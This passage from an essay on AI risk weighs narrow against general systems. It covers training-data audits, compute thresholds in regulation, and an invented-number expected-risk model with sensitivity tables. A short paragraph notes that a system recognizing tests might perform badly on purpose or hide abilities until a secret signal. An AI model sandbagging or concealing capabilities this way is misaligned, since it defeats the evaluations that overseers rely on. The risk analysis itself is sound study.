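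An audit of the training data avoids some of these problems. A system trained only on flow and pressure readings has had little opportunity to learn about persuasion. The audit is much less informative if the data includes engineers' maintenance notes, because a few thousand pages of them could describe the staff, the alarms and the shutdown procedure.

All tests of behaviour are less reliable when the system can recognize a test. Such a system might perform badly on purpose, or hide an ability until it receives a signal that the testers don't know about. A chess engine can't do this, because it has no representation of tests or testers. Test results are therefore more reliable for plainly narrow systems than for the doubtful cases that the tests are meant to settle.

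Regulators sometimes use the amount of training computation as a substitute for judging how general a system is. According to Stan, the US bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each word fragment in the data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. An advantage of this rule is that developers can calculate the number before training starts. But the rule doesn't measure breadth, so it would cover a chess program trained with enough computation and miss a general model trained with less. As methods improve, developers can also get the same abilities from fewer operations.

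### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up, and they serve only to show which inputs matter most. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.5 in the strict reading, 0.35 in the harm-only reading and 0.15 in the unrestricted reading. They think a particular narrow system would cause a catastrophe through a wrong goal with probability 0 if the strict reading is true, 0.02 if the harm-only reading is true and 0.10 if the unrestricted reading is true. The small figure for the harm-only reading allows for unusually bad luck. The risk from the narrow system is then

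0.5 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.022.

They put the risk from a general system at 0.20 on every reading, so a narrow system looks about nine times safer. But suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the system is in fact general, perhaps because the tests missed something or because somebody later connected it to a language model. The total risk becomes

0.8 × 0.022 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.0176 + 0.04 = 0.0576.

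About 0.04 of that 0.058, or roughly 70%, comes from the chance that the system isn't narrow after all. It is still less than a third of the risk from deliberately building a general system. The next table shows how the 0.058 total changes when one input is halved or doubled. When a credence changes, the credence in the strict reading changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
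|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is in fact general | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| Risk from a general system | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Credence in the unrestricted reading | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| Risk from a narrow system on that reading | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| Credence in the harm-only reading | 0.35 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Risk from a narrow system on that reading | 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

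With these numbers, whether the system is really narrow matters more than which reading is correct. Raising the strict reading's risk from zero to 0.01 brings the total only to about 0.062. In a more dangerous domain, the choice of reading can matter more. If the system controlled automated weapons and its risk on the unrestricted reading were 0.5, the narrow case would contribute 0.066 and the chance of hidden generality would still contribute 0.04, for a total of about 0.106.

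Testing lowers the risk by lowering the chance of hidden generality. Suppose a test catches 70% of general systems and never fails a narrow one. If a system passes, the chance that it is general falls from 0.2 to 0.06/0.86, or about 0.07, and the total risk falls to 0.034. But the general systems that pass may be better than average at concealing what they can do. If the risk from those systems were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total would be 0.048, and the test would have reduced the risk by less than half as much as it seemed to.

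None of this accounts for what other developers do. Suppose another developer builds a general system with probability *b*, and that this system also carries a risk of 0.20, independent of the risk *r* from one's own system. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.2*b*).

| Chance that others build a general system | We build nothing | We build the narrow system | We build a general system |
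|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.227 | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, most of the risk comes from other people's systems even if one's own is narrow, which is Yudkowsky's point in item 5. The combined figures treat each developer's risk as independent, which is a simplification. If alignment is hard for one developer, it will probably be hard for the others, which would make the combined figures somewhat lower.

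The table also assumes that building the narrow system doesn't change *b*. If *b* starts at 0.5, building nothing leaves a risk of 0.10. Considering only this risk, the narrow system is worth building if it lowers *b* to about 0.22 or less, perhaps by giving people the medicines they wanted from general AI or by helping to enforce a treaty. A system that has passed the test, with a risk of 0.034, would only need to lower *b* to about 0.34. Building the narrow system could also raise *b*, if the methods and computing centres a company develops for it make a general system cheaper for the next company to build.
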